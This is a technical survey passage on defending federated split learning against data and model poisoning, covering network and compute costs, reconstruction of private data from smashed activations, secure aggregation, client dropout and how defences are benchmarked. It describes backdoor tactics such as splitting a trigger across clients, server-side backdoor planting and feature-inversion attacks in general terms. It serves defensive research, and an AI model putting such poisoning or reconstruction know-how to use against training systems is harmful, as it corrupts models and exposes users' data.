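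Attackers who control several clients can also split a backdoor's trigger between them, a tactic *SoK* (2026) examines in ordinary federated learning. Each client's samples then contain only part of the pattern, which could make them harder to distinguish from clean data. *Hammer and Anvil*, also on ordinary federated learning, finds that different kinds of defence stop different kinds of backdoor, and that outlier detection works best when the backdoor changes the model a lot. This is a good reason to combine sample screening with a robust merger of both halves of the model. A hostile server can manipulate gradients, as in the attack by Yu and colleagues, and it can also plant a backdoor by replacing some of the smashed data and labels it receives, as *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) showed.

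## Fitting the defence to edge hardware and privacy limits

Running a sample screen alongside robust mergers on both servers takes computing power, memory and time that an edge system may not have. The screen and the mergers also need access to data that privacy measures are meant to hide. Only data checks and attestation run on the device, so most of the load falls on the servers.

### What crosses the network

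Smashed data usually makes up most of the traffic. If a ResNet-18 network is cut after its second group of residual blocks, the device turns each 64-by-64-pixel image from TinyImageNet (100,000 training photographs in 200 classes) into 128 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, or 8,192 numbers. At four bytes each, these take up 32.8 kB, which is 2.7 times the size of the raw image.

Suppose 20 devices share these photographs equally and send them in batches of 100. Each device has 5,000 images, so one pass over its data takes 50 batches. The client model has about 683,000 weights. The uploads are:

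| Upload | One device | 20 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed data, one batch | 3.28 MB | 65.5 MB |
| Smashed data, 50 batches | 164 MB | 3.28 GB |
| Client model, once | 2.73 MB | 54.6 MB |

One pass of smashed data is 60 times as large as the client model, and the gradients sent back are as large as the smashed data. On a 20-megabit link, the smashed data takes 66 seconds to upload and the client model takes about one second. Moving the cut one group earlier leaves only 158,000 weights on the device but doubles the smashed data. A shallow cut therefore limits the number of poisoned weights but increases traffic.

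Screening on the main server adds nothing to these figures, because the server already needs the smashed data for training. A separate checking machine would need its own copy. If the main server is in a distant cloud, 3.28 GB must cross the internet in every pass, which is a good reason to put the server near the devices. Several edge sites could still compare their clients by exchanging each class's mean and spread instead of the samples.

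### What checking every batch demands

A client can't finish its backward pass until the main server returns a gradient, so any check on a batch delays training. In the example, the server receives 2,000 samples each time all 20 devices send a batch. The devices need 1.3 seconds to send these samples, and training on them takes the server about 0.8 trillion operations, or at least 0.04 seconds on a 20-teraflop edge server like the one *HASFL* simulates. Comparing every pair of samples adds about 4% to the server's computing, which is a small delay compared with the sending time.

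If the server compares samples from many batches, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples. Comparing all 100,000 images in a pass would take about twice as much computing as the training, and a full table of distances would fill 40 GB. HealSplit builds its graph from such comparisons and also trains five networks besides the server model: a generator, a discriminator, two teachers and a student. One of the formulas Xie and Lyu use to train a teacher inverts a matrix with one row per sample. With a direct method, twice as many samples would take eight times as long.

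TOFD compares summaries of each client's classes, so the computation needed for screening grows only linearly with the number of samples. But it needs several samples of a class to estimate that class's spread. With 200 classes, a batch of 100 contains half an image per class on average. Waiting for the whole pass would provide 25 images per class, but the server would then have to store 3.28 GB of smashed data or train on it before screening it.

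Xie and colleagues put the cost of ordinary server training at

$$O\left(|D|\,T\,N_p\right)$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training samples, $T$ the number of training rounds and $N_p$ the number of weights. They put TOFD's extra cost at

$$O\left(|Z^-|\,T_R\,N_p\right)$$

where $|Z^-|$ is the number of rejected samples and $T_R$ the number of rounds spent training the guidance model. They call this negligible because both $|Z^-|$ and $T_R$ should be comparatively small. The claim about $T_R$ is reasonable, since the guidance model stops training once it converges. The claim about $|Z^-|$ is weaker. If 20% of clients are hostile and poison everything they send, a fifth of all samples could end up in the rejected set.

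The result also leaves out the extra loss term. As printed, that term makes each client's copy of the server model process the rejected samples from all clients. In the main experiment, with 100 clients and batches of 128, 20 hostile clients could produce 2,560 rejected samples at a time. Each copy would then process 20 times as many rejected samples as its own client's batch has samples. Training on a small random selection of the rejected samples would avoid this.

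Xie and colleagues argue that HealSplit's generator and exhaustive inspection require a lot of computation, and they describe TOFD's running time as competitive. This is plausible given HealSplit's five extra networks. But they ran all their experiments on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor with at least 40 GB of memory, so their time comparison doesn't show whether TOFD would keep up on an edge server.

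Simpler defences are the safer choice on limited hardware. *SoK* timed defences for ordinary federated learning on a small digit-recognition network and found that statistical merging rules offered the better balance between computing time and protection. It urges developers to reduce the computation that defences need, especially those that inspect features. *FedNIA* (2025), a defence that analyses how client models respond to noise, has a running time that grows linearly with the number of clients. This is promising for larger systems, but the timing comes from a desktop computer with an RTX 3080 graphics card.

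| Defence | Where it runs | Main cost | What it must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and label cleaning | Device | Extra work on local data | Raw data, which stays on the device |
| Attestation | Device, with checks on a server | Slower training and special hardware | Signed record of the code |
| Robust merging of client models | Federation server, usually at the edge | Comparisons once per merger | Each client's weights |
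| Robust merging of server updates | Main server, at the edge or in the cloud | A gradient or model copy per client | Each client's server update |
| Screening | Main server, at the edge or in the cloud | Work and delay in every batch | Smashed data, and often labels |

### Measurements on edge boards

Researchers have run split training on small boards, but usually without a defence against poisoning. *End-to-End Evaluation of Federated Learning and Split Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) measured training time, memory use and temperature on Raspberry Pi 3 boards with 926 MB of memory. The server was a laptop with a GTX 1050 graphics card, which is much closer to what a shop or clinic might own than an A100 is. *PrivEdge*, a split-federated system for detecting electricity theft, uses Raspberry Pi 4 boards as gateways for smart meters. Each gateway already fills in missing readings,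 extracts features and corrects class imbalance before it runs its part of the network, so a label cleaner would have to share the board with these tasks.

Some figures for edge boards are estimates. *Energy-Efficient Split Learning for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) estimates client times for a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact NVIDIA computer, by scaling measurements from a workstation graphics card. With about 15% of a MobileNetV2 network on the client, the estimate was 26.5 seconds for the client and 0.49 seconds for the server. The client's estimated energy use was 4.5 kJ, which implies an average of 170 watts, nearly three times the board's 60-watt maximum, unless the figure combines several clients. The method assumes energy use is proportional to running time, so the energy estimate probably reflects the workstation card's much higher power consumption.

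The best measurement of a defence on a real board is the Raspberry Pi test of Sentinel, the attestation system. TOFD and HealSplit do their extra work on the server, so they shouldn't slow computation on the device much. No measurement yet shows how long each client waits for its gradient when a modest edge server screens every batch.

### What the server can reconstruct

Screening requires readable smashed data, and class-by-class screening also requires labels. In ordinary federated split learning, the main server already receives both, so screening doesn't give it any new data. Screening conflicts with privacy when clients want to hide this data or when the server keeps it longer to check it.

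Clients have good reason to hide their smashed data. *What Your Features Reveal* presents FIA-Flow, an attack that turns smashed data back into images. The attacker needs only a few images paired with their smashed data, and doesn't need the client model's weights. The attack worked on several kinds of network, including AlexNet and ResNet, and at several layers, so moving the cut a little deeper doesn't guarantee privacy. A main server could easily get the pairs by enrolling its own client. Some merging rules use trusted clients to help spot poison, and a curious operator could use those same clients to get the pairs and reconstruct other people's data.

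A very deep cut makes the data harder to recover, but it leaves most of the computing to the device. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this trade-off for language models, where recovering the text is trivial if the cut comes after the second or third layer. Cutting after layer 30 of 32 makes recovery difficult, but the device then has to do more than 90% of the computing. Image networks may not behave exactly alike, but there too the shallow cut that limits poisoned weights can expose more of the data.

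Adding noise to the smashed data can protect privacy, but it also makes poisoned values harder to detect. Suppose honest values have a standard deviation of 1 and clients add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is about 2.2, so a detection limit of three standard deviations rises from 3 to 6.7. An attacker who adds no noise can then send poisoned values up to 6.7 from the mean without exceeding the limit.

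A U-shaped system avoids exposing the labels by keeping them on the device, but the client then sends gradients to the server, which creates a new exposure. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) warns that a privacy test that omits these gradients gives no valid assurance. Including them increased the recovery of exact documents far more than the average share of words recovered, so a low average can hide the complete exposure of a few people.

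An operator can choose where to cut the model by running reconstruction attacks on their own system, with full access to the client model, at each cut the devices can run. They can then use the shallowest cut at which the reconstructions reveal acceptably little. After each batch, the main server can delete the samples and keep only the mean and spread of each class. HealSplit is harder to run this way because it trains a generator on smashed data, and the generator could reproduce some of that data.

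### Secure aggregation

Client models can also reveal training data. Secure aggregation protects them by letting the federation server learn only the sum of the updates. A common method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 10, where C is the attacker. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds and the other subtracts:

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
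|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7 +4 | 12.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −7 +2 | −3.9 |
| C | 10 | −4 −2 | 4.0 |

The values sent add up to 12.1, the same as the real updates, so the server can calculate the mean. But it can't see that C's real update is 10, and C's masked value is the least extreme of the three. A median or Krum would be choosing between random numbers. *PDSA-FL* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) argues that hiding the models makes poisoning easier in federated learning generally, because most detectors need to read the models.

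In federated split learning, secure aggregation hides each client's weights from the federation server, the only server that could otherwise catch a client that corrupts its weights after its last batch. The main server still sees the smashed data, so it can screen that data for poisoning, but the privacy benefit is smaller than in ordinary federated learning.

ShieldFL tries to provide both privacy and detection by encrypting the updates and comparing them in encrypted form. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe how it works. A trusted key centre splits the decryption key between two servers, so neither can decrypt an update alone. In each round, the servers:

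1. Check that every encrypted update has length 1.
2. Compute each update's cosine similarity to the previous round's merged update, and treat the least similar one as the poisonous baseline.
3. Give each client a weight proportional to one minus its similarity to that baseline.
4. Add up the weighted updates in encrypted form.

If three clients have similarities of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 to the baseline, their weights are 0, 0.47 and 0.53. The first client is the baseline itself, so ShieldFL gives one client no weight even when all of them are honest. With non-IID data, that client is likely to be the one with the most unusual data.

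Encryption greatly increases the amount of data to send. ShieldFL encrypts every number separately, and each encrypted number takes at least 6,144 bits, or 768 bytes. The client model in the traffic example would grow from 2.73 MB to 525 MB, over three times as much as a full pass of smashed data. Encrypting the whole network would take 8.7 GB, so splitting the model saves a lot of data, but the encrypted client model is still large. For each comparison, one server also sends two masked updates to the other, each in both encrypted and partly decrypted form. If all four are the same size, that is 2.1 GB per comparison. Twenty clients need 40 comparisons per round, or about 84 GB between the servers.

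Wu and colleagues also found a privacy flaw in ShieldFL, which hides the two updates in a comparison by adding the same random noise to both. If the values are 1.0 and 0.9 and the noise is 50, the second server receives 51.0 and 50.9 and can calculate that the original values differ by 0.1. Anyone who knows that difference and one of the values can work out the other. Every client receives the previous merged update, so a single client that shares it with that server could expose everyone else's updates.

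The repaired version multiplies the encrypted updates first and adds noise only to the results. It cuts the exchanges per comparison from four to two and packs many numbers into each encrypted message. With the parameters that Wu and colleagues suggest, the encrypted client model would take about 9.6 MB, or 3.5 times its unencrypted size. That is probably a lower bound, because meeting the usual security tables would require slightly stronger parameters. Their scheme also drops clients whose weight is below a threshold, for which they give 0.05 as an example. With 100 clients the average weight is 0.01, so an operator would have to lower that threshold to avoid dropping nearly every client.

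Both schemes protect privacy only if the two servers don't combine the data they hold. Federated split learning already has two servers, but one company often runs both. Even with separate operators, a malicious server could falsify the comparisons, a problem Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

PDSA-FL splits each client's parameters into random parts to hide them, and looks for poisoning by grouping similar clients without revealing their models. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, it resisted poisoning and reduced the clients' computing time, so it looks better suited to weak devices than ShieldFL. However, the work covers ordinary federated learning, so a split-learning operator would still need a separate defence for smashed data.

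A less demanding compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule between them. *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes merging in layers like this, though mainly to cope with uneven data and unreliable devices. The compromise works only when attackers are rare. With 20 clients in five random groups of four, one attacker contaminates one group, but four attackers contaminate three groups on average, which is enough to defeat a median. With ten groups of two, four attackers contaminate fewer than four groups on average, but each client's update is combined with only one other, which weakens privacy.

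### Clients that drop out or join late

Phones run out of battery and sensors lose their connection, so some clients will miss rounds or drop out partway through. This can break secure aggregation. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the values from A and B add up to 8.1 instead of 2.1. PDSA-FL includes a way to remove the effect of dropped clients, and a system based on masks needs one too.

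A client can also disconnect after sending its smashed data but before uploading its weights, so the server model learns from a client whose weights are never merged. An attacker could do this deliberately to avoid inspection by the federation server. With parallel copies of the server model, the main server can discard the copy for any client that didn't finish the round. With a single server model, it has to restore a checkpoint from before that client's batches, which also discards everything the model learned afterwards.

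Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit with all clients taking part in every round, so there is little evidence of how it performs when some are absent. The teacher network that identifies clients would need a new output whenever a client joins. When they changed the number of clients, HealSplit needed a few rounds of fine-tuning before it outperformed DnC.

Partial participation exposes a weakness in TOFD. Its first check compares each client's distance from a class reference with the median distance. If only two clients have samples of the class, the median lies halfway between their distances, and both deviate from it equally. The more distant client's score is then always 0.67, however far away it is. This is below the limit of 3, so both clients pass and their data goes into the reference. This could happen often, because if ten clients take part in a round and each holds two of ten classes, the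 average class has only two clients. The server should require a minimum number of clients per class, or collect several rounds of data before it updates the reference.

The reference for a class also stops updating when no device sends samples of that class. The client model keeps changing in the meantime, so honest samples appear farther from the reference when the class returns. A returning device should download the current client model before it sends anything, because smashed data from an old model can resemble poisoned data.

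SafeSplit has a similar problem with its checkpoints. With ten clients, it tolerates four hostile ones. If three are hostile and four honest clients drop out, three of the remaining six are hostile, which exceeds the limit of two for six clients. The checkpoints also take memory. In the traffic example, the server model is 42 MB, so ten versions need 424 MB and 100 versions need 4.2 GB.

Records of past behaviour go out of date when clients seldom take part. Wu and colleagues keep a credit score for each client and suggest keeping 70 to 95% of the old score at each update. At 90%, about a third of the original score remains after ten updates. A phone that the server picks in 1% of rounds would take about 1,000 rounds to receive ten updates, so an attacker who takes over a well-behaved phone benefits from its good record for a long time. New clients also need low initial weights, or an expelled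 attacker can regain influence by enrolling again.

Rules that treat each round independently avoid most of this. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) proposes one for small connected devices in ordinary federated learning. The server takes the median of the updates and reduces the weight of clients far from it, but ignores small deviations so that honest clients with unusual data keep their influence. The method worked with up to 40% of clients hostile, and its advantages held with 50 clients when only some took part in each round. It needs no trusted data, which makes it a good candidate for merging client models on the federation server.

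An attacker can also cause the absences. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) studies attacks that disrupt a drone's network connection and then impersonate the device. With non-IID data, the attacks lowered accuracy after ten rounds from 55.38% to 39.63% on Raspberry Pi boards and from 76.27% to 68.41% on Jetson boards. Attack intensity went up to 80% on the Raspberry Pis but only 60% on the Jetsons, so the difference between the boards isn't due to hardware alone. A device that reconnects should therefore have to prove its identity, preferably with a key locked in its hardware, before the servers restore its old trust score.

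## Measuring whether a defence works

The same defence can work well in one test and fail in another. When Xie and Lyu had two of ten clients poison their input data on MNIST, the defence DnC kept the model's accuracy at 80.58%. When Xie and colleagues had 20 of 100 clients do the same, also on MNIST, accuracy under DnC was 11.48%, barely better than guessing. An operator who chooses a defence from published figures needs to know how researchers produced them, and should also run their own test.

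### A test procedure

First fix the network, the cut layer and the number of batches between mergers. Then:

1. Train without an attacker, once with the defence and once without it. The difference is what the defence costs when nothing is wrong.
2. Attack the system without the defence. An attack that does no harm here can't show that a defence works.
3. Attack the inputs, labels, smashed data and weights separately, then in combination. Include a backdoor and measure its success rate.
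4. Repeat with several malicious fractions, such as 5, 10, 20 and 30%.
5. Repeat with several levels of non-IID data.
6. Repeat each run with several random seeds, using the same seeds for every defence.
7. Record the time per round, how long clients wait for gradients, and the memory and traffic the defence adds.

Four entry points, used alone or in combination, allow 15 attacks. Testing each attack with four malicious fractions, three levels of non-IID data and five seeds takes 900 runs, plus 15 without an attacker. A smaller plan is to run all 15 attacks at one default setting, then vary the malicious fraction and the level of non-IID data one at a time for the two most damaging attacks. This takes 140 runs per defence, including the 15 without an attacker. It could miss an attack that is harmless at the default setting but harmful elsewhere, so a few spot checks at other settings are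 worthwhile.

Testing defences at several fractions of malicious clients matters because their ranking and the gaps between them can change. In the non-IID tests by Xie and colleagues, the median beat Krum by almost 3 points when 5% of clients were malicious, but Krum was slightly ahead at 15%. TOFD's lead over HealSplit grew from 1.3 points at 5% to 5.3 points at 25%.

A test should pick clients at random if the real server does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that many attack papers put a fixed number of hostile clients in every round. They calculate that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds if the server picks 10% of clients each time. That figure is correct for a single hostile client. But if ten of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks ten, at least one hostile client takes part in 67%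 of rounds, and the chance of at least one taking part in five rounds in a row is 13%. Random selection therefore weakens attacks much less than the calculation suggests, and it gives no protection in a small system where every device joins every round.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between two defences, each averaged over $n$ independent runs, has a standard error of

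$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s = 1$ point and five runs, the standard error is 0.6 points, so a 2-point gap is probably real. For poisoned weights without a defence, Xie and Lyu report a spread of 19.73 points. If that is a standard deviation, the standard error with five runs is 12.5 points, and even a 20-point gap could be due to chance. The main results for TOFD have no error bars, but its ablation results vary by 0.3 to 1.1 points on MNIST. In some cases TOFD beats the next-best method by less than one point, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

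A defence's overhead is most useful when reported in seconds and gigabytes, because a large ratio can still mean a short delay. In *SoK*, a 2025 benchmark of poisoning in ordinary federated learning, Zhang and colleagues found that DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging. If averaging a small network takes 0.1 milliseconds, DnC takes about 74 milliseconds.

Another useful test is to compare a defence with a simpler use of the same resources. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) did this for FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model by estimating what honest clients would have sent. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. In a separate experiment on MNIST, FedRecover needed about 200 GB to store old updates. (Four of the paper's authors also wrote the study of how the cut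 layer limits poisoned weights.)

### Setting the level of non-IID data

Most simulations start with one dataset and divide it unevenly between clients. The usual method draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. For $C$ classes, the probability density of a client's mix $p_1, \dots, p_C$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{C} p_i^{\alpha-1}$$

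When $\alpha$ is large, nearly all mixes are close to equal. When it is well below 1, most clients get a lot of one or two classes and almost nothing of the others. One way to see what a value of $\alpha$ means is to pick two random samples from the same client. The chance that they have the same label is

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{C\alpha+1}$$

For ten classes, this gives:

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of a class's share (mean 10%) | Chance that two samples have the same label |
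|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 points | 55% |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 25% |
| 1 | 9 points | 18% |
| 5 | 4 points | 12% |
| Equal mixes | 0 points | 10% |

Xie and colleagues use a default of 1, which is much closer to equal mixes than to 0.1, the most uneven setting they tried. *SoK* uses 0.5. Papers that report a defence working on "non-IID data" may therefore have used tests of very different difficulty.

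The same $\alpha$ can also produce different data distributions. Some researchers draw a mix of classes for each client and give all clients the same number of samples. Others divide each class among the clients, so some clients end up with far more data than others. A paper should state which method it used.

Another common method of dividing data unevenly among clients, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra samples of one class. Khan and colleagues found that this makes clients within a group nearly identical and gives all clients about the same amount of data. It is also an easier test for a defence. When they attacked the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using the most uneven setting of each method, accuracy fell from 84% to 75% with the grouping method and from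 86% to 59% with Dirichlet sampling.

Both methods change how many samples of each class a client has, but not what those samples look like. Real clients' handwriting and cameras differ, so Dirichlet tests may understate how often class-by-class screens like TOFD raise false alarms. FEMNIST is a better test because it includes real differences in handwriting.

### What the metrics hide

A defence that performs badly without an attack can still look good if judged by its accuracy drop. The four methods below are from Xie and colleagues' non-IID tests with poisoned input data. Accuracy without an attack is the accuracy under attack plus the reported drop.

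| Method | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.63% | 10.29% | 83.34 |
| SparseFed | 77.05% | 10.19% | 66.86 |
| Krum | 88.21% | 87.15% | 1.06 |
| TOFD | 92.48% | 90.08% | 2.40 |

The attack reduces both plain averaging and SparseFed, which applies only the largest changes in the merged update, to guessing. SparseFed's accuracy falls 16 points less only because it was lower before the attack. Krum has the smallest drop, but it is less accurate than TOFD both with and without the attack. It is fairer to compare the defended model under attack with an undefended model that nobody attacked. By that measure, Krum loses 6.5 points and TOFD loses 3.6.

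Neither a model's accuracy nor a drop in it shows whether the model has a backdoor. *SoK* tested RFA, a defence that merges updates by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, against seven attacks meant to make the model give particular wrong answers, most of them backdoors. On MNIST, RFA had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but the attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it was the most accurate defence in the comparison, at 75.5%, but the attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time.

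The benchmark also combines the two measures into one score:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

The best possible score is 2. A model that keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 25% of the time scores 1.75, and so does a model with no working backdoor that has lost a quarter of its accuracy. Operators would respond to these problems very differently, so the separate figures are more useful than the combined score.

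Most papers report the attack success rate only at the end of training, when it may be fluctuating. If it alternates between 90% and 10%, the result depends on which round is last. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds, which in this example gives a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Their printed formula for the mean needs correcting because it sums one more round than it divides by. With 100 rounds, it would give 88% for a constant rate of 80%.

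A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Suppose 100 clients each send 128 samples and 20 of the clients poison everything they send, so 2,560 of the 12,800 samples are poisoned. A screen that detects 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones catches 2,432 poisoned samples and discards 512 honest ones. If only one client is hostile, the same screen catches about 122 poisoned samples and discards about 634 honest ones, about five times as many.

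The operator should also check the false alarm rate for each client, because it matters whose samples the screen discards. Those 512 honest samples could be about six from each honest client, which would hardly matter, or the entire batches of four people with unusual data.

A low false alarm rate does not by itself show that a defence works. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates don't match a prediction based on their earlier updates. It made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST it missed every attacker while raising no false alarms. If 20% of clients are hostile, a detector that flags nobody still classifies 80% of clients correctly.

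Overall accuracy can hide harm to particular clients or classes. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and most clients were below 66%. In another test, they removed 90% of the samples from every CIFAR-10 class except one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 42.66% they measured with balanced classes. The one large class raised the overall figure, but the average accuracy per class was only 27%. Of the 50 defence papers they surveyed, 4% reported results for individual clients.

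### Two tables that disagree

The papers on HealSplit and TOFD should be easy to compare. Yuhan Xie and Chen Lyu worked on both, and both papers report tests on MNIST with a ResNet-18 network and 20% of clients hostile. They also use the same learning rates for training and for the attack. These are the test accuracies with evenly distributed data:

| Method | Inputs, HealSplit paper | Inputs, TOFD paper | Labels, HealSplit paper | Labels, TOFD paper |
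|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.12% | 10.73% | 79.23% | 60.02% |
| Median | 46.42% | 88.85% | 80.44% | 83.00% |
| Krum | 76.77% | 91.96% | 82.95% | 89.80% |
| FLTrust | 76.48% | 11.01% | 55.56% | 69.39% |
| DnC | 80.58% | 11.48% | 80.43% | 66.50% |
| ShieldFL | 83.73% | 11.29% | 78.18% | 70.54% |
| HealSplit | 96.86% | 91.28% | 96.72% | 67.17% |

Against poisoned inputs, ShieldFL is the best of the older defences in the first paper but performs close to random guessing in the second. The median ranks last among the five older defences in the first paper and second in the other. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the spreads Xie and Lyu report for these results are all below 4 points.

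HealSplit's result for false labels fell by almost 30 points. The lower figure is more plausible, because HealSplit detects poisoned data using a graph that ignores labels. Xie and Lyu presumably had HealSplit's original code for the second paper, so a faulty reimplementation is less likely to explain its result than those of the other methods.

The known differences between the HealSplit and TOFD set-ups are the number of clients (10 and 100), the batch size (64 and 128) and the number of training epochs (100 and 300). If the clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each has 6,000 in HealSplit and 600 in TOFD, so one pass over a client's data takes 94 batches in HealSplit and five in TOFD. Clients that train for longer between mergers drift further apart, which affects any rule that compares their updates.

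The number of clients could explain part of DnC's collapse. When Xie and Lyu added clients in a separate experiment that poisoned both inputs and smashed data, DnC got much worse. HealSplit remained stable in that experiment, yet its accuracy under the same combined attack is 13.5 points lower in the TOFD paper. Neither paper isolates the cause. Finding it would require starting from one set-up and changing one setting at a time.

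Some of the older methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Bulyan needs at least 11 clients to tolerate two hostile ones, and the HealSplit tests had ten. The settings for those tests give the trimmed mean a parameter of 10, without a unit. If that is a percentage, the rule dropped one client's value at each end, which is too few for two attackers. Bulyan's condition holds with 100 clients, but it still reached only 10.33% against poisoned inputs. Krum, which Bulyan normally uses as its first step, reached 91.96%, and this difference is odd enough to justify checking the code.

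Operators should compare methods only within the same results table, and give little weight to a ranking until it has been reproduced in a set-up like their own.

### The *SoK* benchmark

A common benchmark avoids some of these problems by running every method in the same code. *SoK* covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, making 2,040 settings. The table gives averages over the attacks that aim for particular wrong answers:

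| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Attack success, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 88.4% | 29.1% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.7% | 32.5% | 68.0% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 94.2% | 18.8% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 95.3% | 22.2% | 67.8% | 17.9% |

FLTrust had the lowest attack success rate of any defence on MNIST but did little better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise, was more consistent. Krum and Multi-Krum were designed to protect accuracy, but they also stopped most of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

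Against attacks on the model's weights, FLTrust and DnC had the highest average accuracy on both datasets. Accuracy fell sharply for most defences when the data was non-IID. On MNIST, when clients sent a gradient after every batch, DnC's average accuracy fell from 95.1% with IID data to 66.1%, and FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0%. FLTrust's fell less, from 95.4% to 88.3%, but it used clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which many operators don't have. According to the benchmark, almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

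Two crude attacks, sending random noise and reversing the sign of the gradient, were among the most damaging on CIFAR-10 when averaged over all 17 defences. Khan and colleagues criticise about 40% of the papers they surveyed for relying on simple attacks. Both findings can be true, because the average includes many weak defences that noise can easily overwhelm. A test should include both crude and careful attacks.

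The results in *SoK* are useful for choosing the rule on the federation server, but the paper does not cover split models, and a client model with only a few layers may behave differently from a whole network. The results don't help with choosing a screen for the main server, and no comparable benchmark for federated split learning appears to exist.

### Small image sets and simulated clients

About 30% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used only MNIST. This is a poor test because MNIST is so easy that even a damaged model can do well on it. When 20% of clients were malicious and clients trained for whole passes over their data between model merges, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. The main results for HealSplit and TOFD are on MNIST. Each paper also covers harder image sets, including photographs of skin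 lesions, but neither covers text, sensor readings or tables, which many edge devices collect.

A test should also use the real system's merging schedule, because how long clients train between merges affects how much an attack lowers accuracy. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which an attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of single-batch updates. When clients trained for longer between merges, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds and the same attack reduced it only to 96%, because the attacker had fewer rounds in which to do damage.

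Small simulations can also exaggerate the danger for very large systems. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 taking part in each round. Under plain averaging, the attack did serious damage when 20% of users were hostile but none when fewer than 2% were. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured small losses with 0.01% hostile users on other datasets, so the safe level seems to depend on the task.

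To make simulation more realistic, Chen and colleagues gave 100 simulated clients uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections, then ran backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. Several attacks became weaker or less stable. On hospital records, an attack that poisons rare inputs still worked, but three others were much less successful. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger between clients succeeded at one level of poisoning, but accuracy on clean data collapsed, so an operator would have noticed. On image and text data, several attacks still worked well. The tests used plain averaging with no defence, so they don't show how realistic conditions affect defences.

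Their survey of software also suggests that operators rarely use the defences researchers propose. Of 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 had no listed protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offered older rules such as Krum and Bulyan. Google, Apple and WeBank have used federated learning in products, but this is not evidence of how well a defence would work if those products were attacked.

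As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of a poisoning defence on a deployed federated split learning system. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests on Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards, mostly with ordinary federated learning.

An operator can safely gather some of the missing evidence by running a screen on live traffic without letting it reject anything. If nearly all the devices are honest, nearly everything the screen flags is a false alarm, so the operator can use the log to get a realistic false alarm rate for each client, and can measure the added delay at the same time. Nobody knows which live samples are poisoned, so to measure detection the operator needs a separate copy of the system and some of their own devices to act as attackers.

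## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

When testing a defence, the devices that play the attacker should do more than replay old attacks, because a real attacker who learns how the defence works will design poisoned data to get past it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) apply the principle from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They studied filters that flag network traffic far from the average, and assumed that the attacker knows both the filter and its current state. A test that uses this kind of attacker is called adaptive.

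### What the test has to specify

An adaptive test is only as strong as the attacker it simulates, so a paper needs to state what the attacker knows, which parts of the defence the attack targets, and how much effort the attacker is allowed. Knowing that a server runs TOFD helps an attacker much less than knowing its current class references. An attack may aim to lower one score or to pass every check. Effort includes the number of hostile clients, the share of data they may poison, and how many attempts they get.

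Kloft and Laskov turn these choices into a procedure. They describe how the filter learns and what the attacker can do, set limits on the attacker, find the best attack within those limits, and calculate how much it can achieve. Finding the best attack matters because when an attack fails, the researchers may simply have chosen a weak one.

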